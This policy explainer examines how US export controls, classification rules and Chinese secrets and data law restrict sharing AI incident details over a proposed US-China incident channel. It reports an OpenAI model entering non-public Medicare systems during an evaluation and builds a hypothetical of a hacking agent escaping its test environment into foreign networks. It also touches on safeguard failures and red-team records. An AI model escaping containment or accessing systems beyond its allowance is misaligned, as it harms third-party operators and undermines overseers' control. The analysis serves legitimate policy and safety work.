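# How export control, classification and state-secrets law limit the sharing of AI incident details

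## What an AI incident notice contains and which laws apply to it

On September 25, 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. Through it, one government could send the other an incident notice, which is a message that an AI system has caused serious harm or come close. A developer can also send an incident notice to a foreign company or a single foreign expert. Notices can concern a failure, a misuse or a near miss.

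US export controls, US classification rules and China's laws on secrets and data restrict which incident details a notice to the other country may include, who may receive them and who must approve their release first. A joint announcement by the two countries' presidents does not change these laws.

### The AI incident channel

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) described the plan as a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, meant to help the two countries reach a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks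 on computers by itself.

Five days later both governments had a short text. The White House released its version late in the evening of September 25, Washington time, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two wordings. Washington announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing announced one for "AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The two countries had just held a first round, which Roytburg (2026) reported on September 24 in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

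The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House presented "super intelligence" as a term both leaders had agreed to use, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI-related incidents". The difference may be harmless, but if the American term came to mean only the most advanced systems, the two sides would have agreed to report different things.

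Three days after the visit, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Beijing now accepted the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and on warnings between particular parties. Spokesman Guo Jiakun did not say it had. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he repeated that the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI and said China was willing to keep talking with the United States through channels such as the intergovernmental dialogue.

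Almost everything the channel needed to work was still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* lists the gaps: who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, and what either side should do after an alert. There was no public deadline either, only Bessent's expectation that each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording covers an American agent that breaks into Chinese servers, but it is less clear whether it covers a criminal in a third country who misuses a freely downloadable Chinese model, or a failure that the developer caught in time.

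ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This would create a second line between the two capitals, and an accident with a military AI system could plausibly belong on either one.

The November talks were supposed to supply some of these details. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published in The Straits Times on November 11, reported Bessent's plans for the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi would meet on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. Under those plans, the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

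The results of the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen were more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as fields for more cooperation. Neither account mentions the incident channel. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

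Bessent's own summary the next day was that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), again doesn't mention the channel. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work.

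The talks produced a principle on military AI, but no publicly known trigger, designated office or opening date for the incident channel. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is running. It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

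Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the Commerce Department tightened export controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes that the meeting left unresolved. Bessent defended them in the same interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI. The controls cover hardware and computing power, but the same department also runs the main US rules on sending technical information abroad.

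### Why a foreign recipient may need details

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual patient or client records had been accessed. The system belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, a foreign public service that had no part in the exercise.

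Suppose the operator of such a service is told only that a developer's model was in its system in June. The operator knows to investigate, but to search its logs it needs dates, network addresses and the names of the accounts the model used. It also needs to know how the model got in so that it can block that route, which a human intruder could use too. A finding of "no evidence" of access to records is only as reliable as the logs behind it. The developer holds some of those logs and the operator holds others, so they have to compare what the logs show before either can be confident in the finding.

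Between rivals, incident details can also help distinguish an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarized by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or how to react to one, so either side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, a security team in Shanghai that finds an American AI agent moving through a company's servers has no obvious way to tell a botched test from espionage. A prompt notice helps if the team believes it, and the team has more reason to believe a notice whose times and traces match its own logs.

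In the same article, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested that the two countries could start small by trading technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even this. The suggestion is sensible, but it may not go far enough, because the useful part of a notice cannot always be separated from the sensitive part. A description of an unpatched software flaw, for example, helps attackers for the same reason it helps defenders.

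### The incident file

The laws can be compared by applying each one to the same hypothetical case. A US developer is testing an agent's hacking skills in an environment that its engineers believe is sealed but that is connected to the internet. The agent gets out, mistakes real systems for part of the exercise, and enters the networks of companies in several countries, including China. The developer stops the agent and investigates, as do US agencies. Together, the developer and the agencies end up with eight kinds of material, which make up the incident file.

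| Item | Content | What a foreign recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bare fact of the incident, its time and the systems affected | Start looking, and rule out a deliberate attack |
| B | Signs of intrusion, such as network addresses and file names, and the fix | Find the agent's traces, remove them and close the route |
| C | A software flaw that the agent used and that nobody has patched yet | Shield the affected product until a patch exists |
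| D | How the developer's safeguards failed | Check whether its own safeguards have the same weakness |
| E | The model's capability scores and details of its training | Judge how dangerous the agent is and whether similar models would behave alike |
| F | Transcripts with hazardous biological, nuclear or cryptographic content | See exactly what the agent produced, and how harmful it is |
| G | The model weights, or access to the model | Reproduce the failure independently |
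| H | Intelligence on how the event was detected | Judge how reliable the warning is |

Transcripts with hazardous content (item F) get into the file because investigators keep everything the agent wrote, and an agent under test may have answered questions about pathogens or nuclear materials shortly before it broke out. It may also have found a weakness in the encryption that protected one of the companies. Model weights (item G) are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Giving an outside expert access to the model reveals less, because the expert sends it questions while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Intelligence about detection (item H) exists only if a government noticed the agent by its own means, for example because an intelligence service was already watching one of the foreign networks.

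The items are ordered very roughly by sensitivity, from what a developer would send to a stranger to what a government would hesitate to send to an ally. The order is not a legal ranking, and the boundaries between items are not sharp. The sentence "the agent came in through the file-transfer program" belongs to item C until the program's maker ships a patch, and to item B afterwards. An honest account of why a safeguard failed (item D) may be impossible without saying how the developer trained the model (item E). A real notice would mix several items, and the most restricted passage can delay the rest unless someone separates them.

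In the reverse case, the developer is Chinese. Its agent leaves a test in the same way and enters companies' systems in several countries, including the United States. The file contains the same eight items, except that item H comes from a Chinese security service. Chinese law governs what may leave China, but US law still matters because American companies may reply to the notice. A US company that replies with its own logs and an analysis of the flaw is sending technical information to China, so it must consider the same US legal questions as any other American sender.

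### Who speaks, who listens and what is said

Whether an item may go abroad depends on three things that are easy to run together.

An incident notice may come from a developer or a government agency. A developer mostly holds its own trade and technical information, and must comply with export rules before sending it. A government agency may also hold state secrets, and has its own procedures for releasing them.

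The recipient may be a government, a company or an individual. The law may treat a Chinese ministry, a Chinese hosting firm whose servers the agent entered and a Chinese university researcher quite differently, even though a news report would call all three "China". For some purposes, a Chinese engineer in the developer's California office is also a foreign recipient.

The content is whatever the notice contains, item by item.

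Distinguishing between these matters especially for the AI incident channel, because it links two governments and a company will often be the first to know about an incident. In the hypothetical case, the developer tells a US agency, the agency tells its Chinese counterpart, and the counterpart tells the hosting firm. Each of these three messages has its own sender and recipient, and the United States has little control over the last one. If the developer instead writes directly to the hosting firm, a single message arrives sooner, but a private company has decided to send technical details to China.

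### The laws and the agencies that run them

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including dual-use items, which also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations and decides license applications.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) set stricter rules for military items and related technical data. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers them. They may apply if, for example, the agent was built for a military customer or a transcript contains weapons data.

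Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Officials in many agencies have the authority to classify information, and the Information Security Oversight Office, at the National Archives, supervises the system.

Restricted Data is a separate regime for nuclear-weapons information, which US law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The Department of Energy administers the regime under the Atomic Energy Act.

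China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers formally graded state secrets and work secrets, which are unclassified official matters whose leak would harm an agency's work. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees the law.

China's Data Security Law and the rules under it allow "important data", a legal category, to leave the country only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

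China has separate rules on how companies and researchers report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and on when they may publish the flaws or pass them on.

China also has its own export controls, including a catalog of technologies that may not leave the country at all or may leave only with a license. The Ministry of Commerce runs the licensing.

More than one of these regimes can apply to the same item, and approval under one is not approval under another. For example, a BIS license to send an analysis to Shenzhen would not declassify any classified paragraph in it from an intelligence agency.

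## When incident information counts as an export

A US developer with an incident file will usually meet the EAR first, because they apply to private companies and to ordinary unclassified information. An email to Shanghai can be an export, and so can a phone call. Whether an incident notice needs a license depends on four questions, in this order:

1. Is the information "technology" or software, as the EAR define those words?
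2. If so, is it "subject to the EAR", or does an exclusion take it out?
3. If it is subject to the EAR, does it have an ECCN, the code of an entry on the US list of controlled items, or is it EAR99, the residual class for everything unlisted?
4. Given that classification, does the destination, the end use or the recipient make a license necessary?

If the information is not technology or software, or if an exclusion applies, the sender does not need to consider the EAR further. Otherwise, the sender may still not need a license, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* explicitly separates being subject to the EAR from needing a license.

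The definitions behind these questions are in parts 734 and 772 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended both parts on November 19, 2026, through its new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary mentions no change to the definition of technology or to the exclusions for published information and research, so the August 2026 wording of those provisions probably still applies.

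### What counts as technology

Under the EAR, technology is information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining or repairing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the main terms broadly. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. "Production" runs from product engineering to quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. People can share technology in conversation as well as in blueprints. Software is a separate category that includes programs whether or not they are needed to build something else.

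The word "necessary" limits what counts as technology. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to frequently asked questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that information on an item's basic function or purpose is not technology. A specification that gives only size, weight and performance requirements probably isn't either. Information outside the definition is also outside the EAR, with a minor exception for boycott rules. BIS made this explicit in the accompanying final rule, which has the same title and year, and no commenter objected.

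Technology is legally exported when someone sends it out of the country or "releases" it to a foreign person. A release can be an oral or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology. A release to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The foreign person must actually get to see the technology, not just have theoretical access to it.

Encrypting the notice doesn't avoid export controls, because a Chinese recipient has to decrypt it to use it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that sending unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. But in its FAQs, BIS wrote of a similar case that opening encrypted technology on a US server requires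 the same authorization as an export to Britain if the employee who opens it is British.

The EAR restrict practical help less than information. They control items rather than services, with exceptions mainly for weapons programs and military intelligence. A US security firm may therefore help a Chinese company clean its servers, as long as it releases no technology that needs a license while doing so.

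### From jurisdiction to a license

If a passage in the incident file is technology or software, it is almost certainly subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, because the EAR cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere. This also affects the reverse case, in which a Chinese developer's agent enters American systems. Once the Chinese developer's technical account is on a server in California, it is subject to the EAR, and an American company that sends it back to China with comments is exporting it. The EAR may also apply to transfers within China, such as when a Chinese ministry passes American technology to a hosting firm in Shanghai. That step may count as an "in-country transfer", although BIS presumably has few means of policing one.

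The third question decides most cases. Under the list's general rule for technology, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces, an entry covers technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" is narrower here than in everyday use and means only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels", or the controlled characteristics or functions. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. Three production techniques together achieve 399 megahertz, and adding two more achieves 400. Only those two are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

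Where an entry controls "use" technology, information falls under that control only if it covers all six elements of use, from operation to refurbishing, unless the entry names individual elements. So instructions for operating a listed item can be technology subject to the EAR and still fall outside that item's entry.

Technology without an entry is EAR99. It can usually go to China without a license, but not to every recipient or for every purpose. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, stresses that unlisted US items are still subject to end-user and end-use controls. A notice that would otherwise need no license could need one if the hosting firm involved is on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organizations.

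Information about how to build an ordinary commercial model is probably EAR99 in most cases. Cremean found that US controls had fallen mostly on hardware, and that the existing software controls "exclusively target niche, closed-weight AI". The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had added controls on model weights. However, the list's computer category does cover technology for developing "intrusion software" (roughly, software that gets past a computer's defenses) and certain tools for creating or directing it. A developer that trains and tests an agent for hacking may be closer to falling under those entries than it realizes.

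### Published to everyone, forbidden to one

The second question involves a broad exclusion for published information. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once it is available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *Published*). Posting it on an open website is enough, and the posting itself doesn't require a license because, as BIS put it, the EAR do not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question".

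Suppose the developer's analysis of its safeguard failure (item D) contains one page of technology that needs a license for China. The EAR do not prohibit the developer from posting that page on its website, where any Chinese laboratory or ministry can read it. But the developer needs a license to email the page in confidence to the security team in Shanghai whose servers its agent entered, even though the email would spread the technology far less.

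There is some logic to excluding published information. BIS explained, in the case of patents, that anyone can obtain information from the public record and pass it on, so export controls could not restrict access to it. Companies also have a fairly strong reason not to publish, because they would lose their secret. One commenter on the draft definitions called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time online, and another warned of intentional abuse, but BIS confirmed the exclusion in the final rule. The futility of controlling public information is a good reason to exclude it, but it doesn't justify making it harder to warn one victim, as incident notices often need to do, than to warn the whole world.

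The publication has to be genuine. An invitation-only conference can qualify if the organizers choose participants for their competence and let them take notes, but a meeting that bans all notes cannot. A closed dialogue between American and Chinese experts would usually not qualify, since its value often lies in its confidentiality. A members-only group of companies that exchange threat reports probably wouldn't either.

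It also matters whether the developer publishes the text before sharing it privately. A draft counts as published when its author sends it to co-authors, journal editors, organizers of open conferences or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public. The list doesn't mention a hosting firm that receives the text a day early so that it can protect itself. The list only gives examples, so the developer could argue that the firm should count too, but it would be safer to post the text first and then send the link. After that, the developer can repeat the published passages in private, but the first question applies again to anything it adds.

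A developer often cannot sensibly use this route. Posting an unpatched flaw (item C) exposes it to attackers, and posting hazardous transcripts (item F) could be worse. A company that publishes its training methods gives up trade secrets and may break confidentiality promises to its customers. The exclusion also covers only unclassified information, and some encryption software and some computer files for making firearms stay subject to the EAR even after publication. Meeting the EAR test doesn't determine whether technical data is controlled under the ITAR, which have their own concept of the "public domain".

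### Research results and redactions

The exclusion for fundamental research is more useful to a developer that wants to talk before it publishes. It covers technology and software that result from research in science, engineering or mathematics and that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind that "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons.

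A company laboratory can qualify, just as a university can. In one example from BIS's FAQs, a scientist in an industrial laboratory wants to discuss unpublished laser research with a Vietnamese colleague. If the company reviews the results to decide whether to withhold them, they are subject to the EAR. Once the company has cleared everything for publication, and the scientist intends to publish, the two can talk freely before anything is published. BIS gives a similar answer for university research and a Chinese scientist, whether they meet in the United States or in China. It adds that the American should probably assume the Chinese scientist will be "debriefed later about anything of potential military value".

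An incident investigation is unlikely to start out as research of this kind, because the company's lawyers and security staff will probably restrict it immediately. The findings then stay subject to the EAR until someone clears them for publication.

If researchers write a paper on the failure but withhold one passage because it could help attackers, that passage becomes subject to the EAR under the FAQs, while the rest of the paper does not. The change isn't retroactive, so earlier conversations about the passage stay lawful, but later ones may need a license. Redaction therefore leaves the most dangerous details under export control, even though foreign defenders may need them.

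### Items A to E

Item A, the bare fact of the incident, contains no controlled technology. Knowing that an agent entered certain systems at a certain time does not equip anyone to develop, produce or use anything, so the analysis of item A ends at the first question. The developer can add that the agent is a language model that writes software and was being tested for its hacking skills, since that describes only the agent's basic function and purpose.

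The network addresses and file names in Item B likewise identify traces. Even if someone argued that a victim needs them to maintain its server, they would hardly be "peculiarly responsible" for anything on the list. But a script the agent left behind is software, so the developer has to classify it before sending a copy.

The fix can also be technology, because the definition includes repair. Advice to switch off a service or change a setting will rarely be more than EAR99. But an engineer who explains how to rewrite the vulnerable component is sharing technology for developing or producing a new item, because under a note to the definition, a modified design creates a new item. If the component is an encryption product with its own entry, the explanation could fall under a related entry. Sharing a fix that the product's maker has already published avoids most of these problems.

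Item C adds detail to the bare notice. The warning "Disconnect your file-transfer program, it has a serious flaw" gives the operator something to do and reveals very little. A step-by-step account of the flaw lets a reader build an attack, so it may count as technology for developing intrusion software, and working attack code is itself software. The EAR relax certain controls for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", but the definition of each requires a recipient who is responsible for conducting or coordinating the remedy. The product's maker, and probably the hosting firm, fit that description better than a university researcher who is merely interested in the flaw.

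Item D is the hardest to classify. "The monitor did not cover the agent's network traffic" reports a failure, and nobody could build a monitor from it. "We have retrained the monitor on these examples, with these settings, and it now stops the agent under these conditions" explains how to build and operate one. The second statement is development technology by any natural reading, and it is the one another laboratory would most want. Most real accounts will fall between the two. An engineer usually has to explain how a safeguard worked to explain why it failed, and that can be a large part of how to make one. The EAR set no threshold of detail beyond the word "necessary", and the 2016 FAQs, which use examples such as lasers and aircraft switches, offer little guidance on AI safeguards.

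This uncertainty may not matter if the information would be EAR99 anyway, which is likely for a safeguard on a general commercial model. It matters much more if the developer has specially modified the agent for offensive hacking, because that version might fall under the entries for intrusion tools. The "required" test would then separate training methods common to all models from the information that gives this one its controlled function. A truthful account of the failure could easily need to include some of that information.

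The parts of Item E are easier to classify. Capability scores are probably not technology because, like the performance figures in a specification, they show how good the agent is at hacking, not how to make another. Training details plainly are technology. Less obviously, so are many testing methods, because "development" includes the testing of prototypes.

This is relevant to Bessent's plan for the two countries to share testing methods. A benchmark that is already public can be shared freely, but an unpublished test suite and the software that runs it are subject to the EAR. Most such material would presumably be EAR99, so whether it needs a license would depend on who receives it. If American and Chinese engineers were drafting a testing standard for publication, a separate exclusion would cover EAR99 technology they released for that work.

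### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer

The sender classifies its own information and is responsible for the result. A developer in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, but an incident may not leave time to wait for either. Under part 734, exporters also may not rely on either document as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists the current maximums for a criminal violation as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The administrative maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and was still listed in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in August 2026. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse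 in government funding had left it without inflation data for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The cancellation covers export-control penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

Only a willful violation is a crime, but the civil provision, in CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, applies to "each violation" whether or not it was willful, so an honest misreading of the rules can still lead to a fine. The fixed sum is probably the effective maximum for each violation, because an incident notice usually has no price. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could be much worse than a fine for a developer with customers around the world.

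Enforcement need not go that far, because an investigation may end with no action or a warning letter, according to the agency's penalty guidelines in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy. A company that sent an urgent warning in good faith would have a reasonable case for leniency, but it would have to make that case after sending the notice. If its lawyer instead removes the doubtful paragraph, the company runs no risk under the EAR, but the operator in Shanghai has to search its servers without the information in that paragraph.

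## Sharing with foreign nationals inside the United States

A developer can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled method to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US law counts the explanation as an export to China. Export controls may therefore limit who can help investigate an incident, even before the developer considers whom to warn.

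### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a deemed export, in part 734 of the EAR, as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, so a foreign colleague may be allowed to run a tool but not to read its source code. Disclosure in conversation counts, as it does for any other release. Anyone who shares a password knowing that it will give someone unauthorized access to controlled files needs the same authorization as for sharing the files themselves.

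According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the rule exists because working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to pass on design know-how. The rule doesn't restrict hiring, but a company that employs a Chinese engineer may need a license before showing that engineer a particular document.

The company needs a license to share controlled technology with a foreign colleague only if sending it to the colleague's home country would require a license and no license exception is available. The company can therefore need a license to show a page to a Chinese member of a team but not to show the same page to a British member.

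### Whose nationality counts

The rule does not apply to permanent residents (green-card holders), naturalized citizens, or certain protected people, such as refugees and those granted asylum. Under the EAR, a Chinese citizen with a green card can see whatever an American colleague can see.

For everyone else, what counts under the EAR is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the FAQs, an Indian citizen who is a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while visiting Germany or the United States. Someone who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. In unclear cases, BIS can decide on request, based on the person's family, professional and financial ties.

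The ITAR are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under the ITAR is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A release to the Canadian who grew up in China would therefore also count as an export to China, and the State Department's policy is normally to refuse licenses for exports of military technical data there.

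Whether a release requires a license can depend on the recipient's employer as well as their nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List. Because the visitor still works for the listed organization, a release to the visitor counts as a release to that organization, and the license requirement covers any technology subject to the EAR. By the same logic, letting a visiting researcher on leave from a listed Chinese university read an engineer's EAR99 notes on repairing a server might require a license.

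### A response team with three foreign members

Suppose the developer's response team in San Francisco has an American lead and three colleagues on work visas. A British engineer maintains the monitoring system, a Canadian biologist reviews hazardous outputs, and a Chinese engineer trained the agent for its hacking tests.

Nationality hardly matters on the first day, because the bare facts and simple fixes in items A and B will rarely need a license. The step-by-step account of the unpatched flaw (item C) may be the first to cause difficulties. If it is controlled technology, posting it in the team's chat releases it to every foreign colleague who reads it. The relief for vulnerability disclosure and incident response may cover the post, but the lead has to work out whether it does.

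Working out the classification takes much longer than removing the Chinese engineer from the chat, but removal partly cuts the team off from the person who may know the agent best. The engineer can still tell the lead everything about the agent's training, because a transfer within the United States to someone who is not a foreign person isn't an export. The lead can't reply with controlled details. If the training itself involved controlled technology, the developer should already have obtained a license for this engineer, and that license might cover some of the investigation.

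This issue arises whether or not the developer plans to notify anyone in China, and it would arise even if the agent had entered only American networks. The position of foreign staff is a practical concern for AI developers, since a June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

If the team hands over to the developer's London office for the night, sending controlled technology there is an ordinary export to Britain. If someone in London then shows it to a colleague from a third country, that is a deemed reexport, the foreign counterpart of a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm whose non-permanent employee comes from another country and needs the technology for the job. The firm must obtain any license that a transfer to the employee's country would require.

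Nationality therefore still matters when the work moves abroad, although part 734 relaxes the restrictions. The London office may show the technology to a Canadian if the office received it lawfully and knows that an export to Canada would also have been allowed. Further exemptions cover permanent and regular employees, with conditions that depend on their nationality, but an outside consultant hired for the emergency may not qualify. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports*, remote access can also be a release, so keeping the consultant at home doesn't avoid the problem.

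### What safety testers already face

Lawyers have worked out the effects of these rules in most detail for biological safety testing. Developers test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the testers handle much the same material as investigators would find in item F. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of such weapons may be making that spread more likely. Their longer white paper covers the law and technical detail in more depth.

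Their argument begins with the records of model testing. Testers ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, discuss weapon ideas with it at length, and try to get around its safeguards. The records contain the prompts, the answers and notes on which tricks worked.

The EAR control some of this material, including proprietary information about producing pathogens and toxins such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The exclusion for published information rarely applies, because developers keep their test results confidential. A model trained only on public text can also combine it into information that nobody has published.

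Many of the people best able to judge such answers are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues point to experts from Canada, Britain and the European Union, and to a small group of outside evaluators that includes Britain's government AI safety institute. They cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed and helped to fix weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. If an American tester shares controlled results with such an expert, even in the same office, that is an export. A single round of testing could require several authorizations from two agencies with different criteria.

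A first authorization can take a month or more, but competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. A developer can delay its product, restrict the work to US persons and accept a poorer test, or risk breaking the law.

This last step is weaker for some testers than for others. The EAR require no license to share certain biological technologies with members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. Its members include Britain and Canada but not China. As Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, this may be enough for a developer whose foreign testers come mostly from member countries. Both agencies can also issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A developer can plan a testing program around getting these authorizations. Incident response can't wait a month for one, but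 the developer could at least seek authorization for its regular response staff in advance. That would not help with an expert whom nobody expected to need.

### Why the ITAR are stricter

The Australia Group rule does not cover military material. The ITAR control "technical data", which includes information required for the design, development, production or operation of defense articles. Defense articles include biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* lists much the same ways of releasing technical data as the EAR does.

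The EAR allow various releases without an individual license, including those to certain government recipients under License Exception GOV, whereas the ITAR require State Department authorization for almost every release of technical data to a foreign person. The ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

The British engineer on the response team may therefore be free to read an unpublished method for producing Nipah virus but need State Department authorization to hear about a model's proposed method for weaponizing anthrax. Even an informal discussion of that anthrax method could be an export.

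### Could testing count as helping to build a weapon?

The EAR also prohibit US persons, wherever they are, from providing without authorization a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an American safety tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for a weapon. They say this should not be a violation, because testing a model in good faith is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. But they know of no explicit BIS guidance confirming this, and they worry that researchers will hold back for fear of prison.

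The worry seems somewhat overstated for an ordinary test, since nobody involved is making a weapon and the tester knows that. It applies more strongly to an incident. An investigator who reruns the agent's prompts to find out how far it would have gone is doing ordinary testing, but sending a corrected version of the protocol to a foreign laboratory to ask whether it would work looks much more like assistance. The laboratory's purposes would matter, and the investigator may know little about them.

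### How strong the evidence is

In an October 2025 submission to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a similar complaint, listing export licensing among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). The submission refers to a "lengthy license approval process" for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI asked BIS and the State Department either to authorize such work in general or to confirm that it needed no authorization. Asking for confirmation suggests that the company was unsure how far the rules applied to it.

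The submission names no test that OpenAI delayed or abandoned, and no license that an agency refused. It is also a lobbying document, mostly about energy and industry. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a sign that the obstacles "appear to pose genuine operational challenges", which is a fair but cautious reading. Their article names no such case either. The legal restrictions are real, and a leading developer has complained about them, but the claims that they have caused testers to miss a dangerous capability and would slow an incident response are predictions.

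Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the controls. If a public model passes controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export, which gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues want to make testing easier but keep the liability, because weakening the controls too much would remove some of this incentive. After an incident, though, fear of penalties could give a developer a reason to record less of what its model produced and to show it to fewer people.

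It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the State Department clarified any of this in 2026. The version of BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance* online in July still relied on a 2016 rule. The agency's deemed-export FAQs date from before 2013, well before chatbots were tested for biological knowledge. Headlines listed with Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks* reported a proposal to ease defense export controls on October 8 and plans for further easing on November 19. Neither headline mentions AI or safety testing.

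### When the model does the exporting

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be an export, just as a person's release of technology can. The legal definitions depend on what the information is for, not on whether an engineer wrote it or a model generated it. A missile guidance schematic, for example, is as useful to an adversary in a chat window as in a leaked document.

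The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. With an expert who had previously analyzed such questions for the State Department, the institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items. The institute did not try to trick the models, and every one produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and it has not disclosed the categories. The tests show that models can release such information, but not how often they do or how useful it would be.

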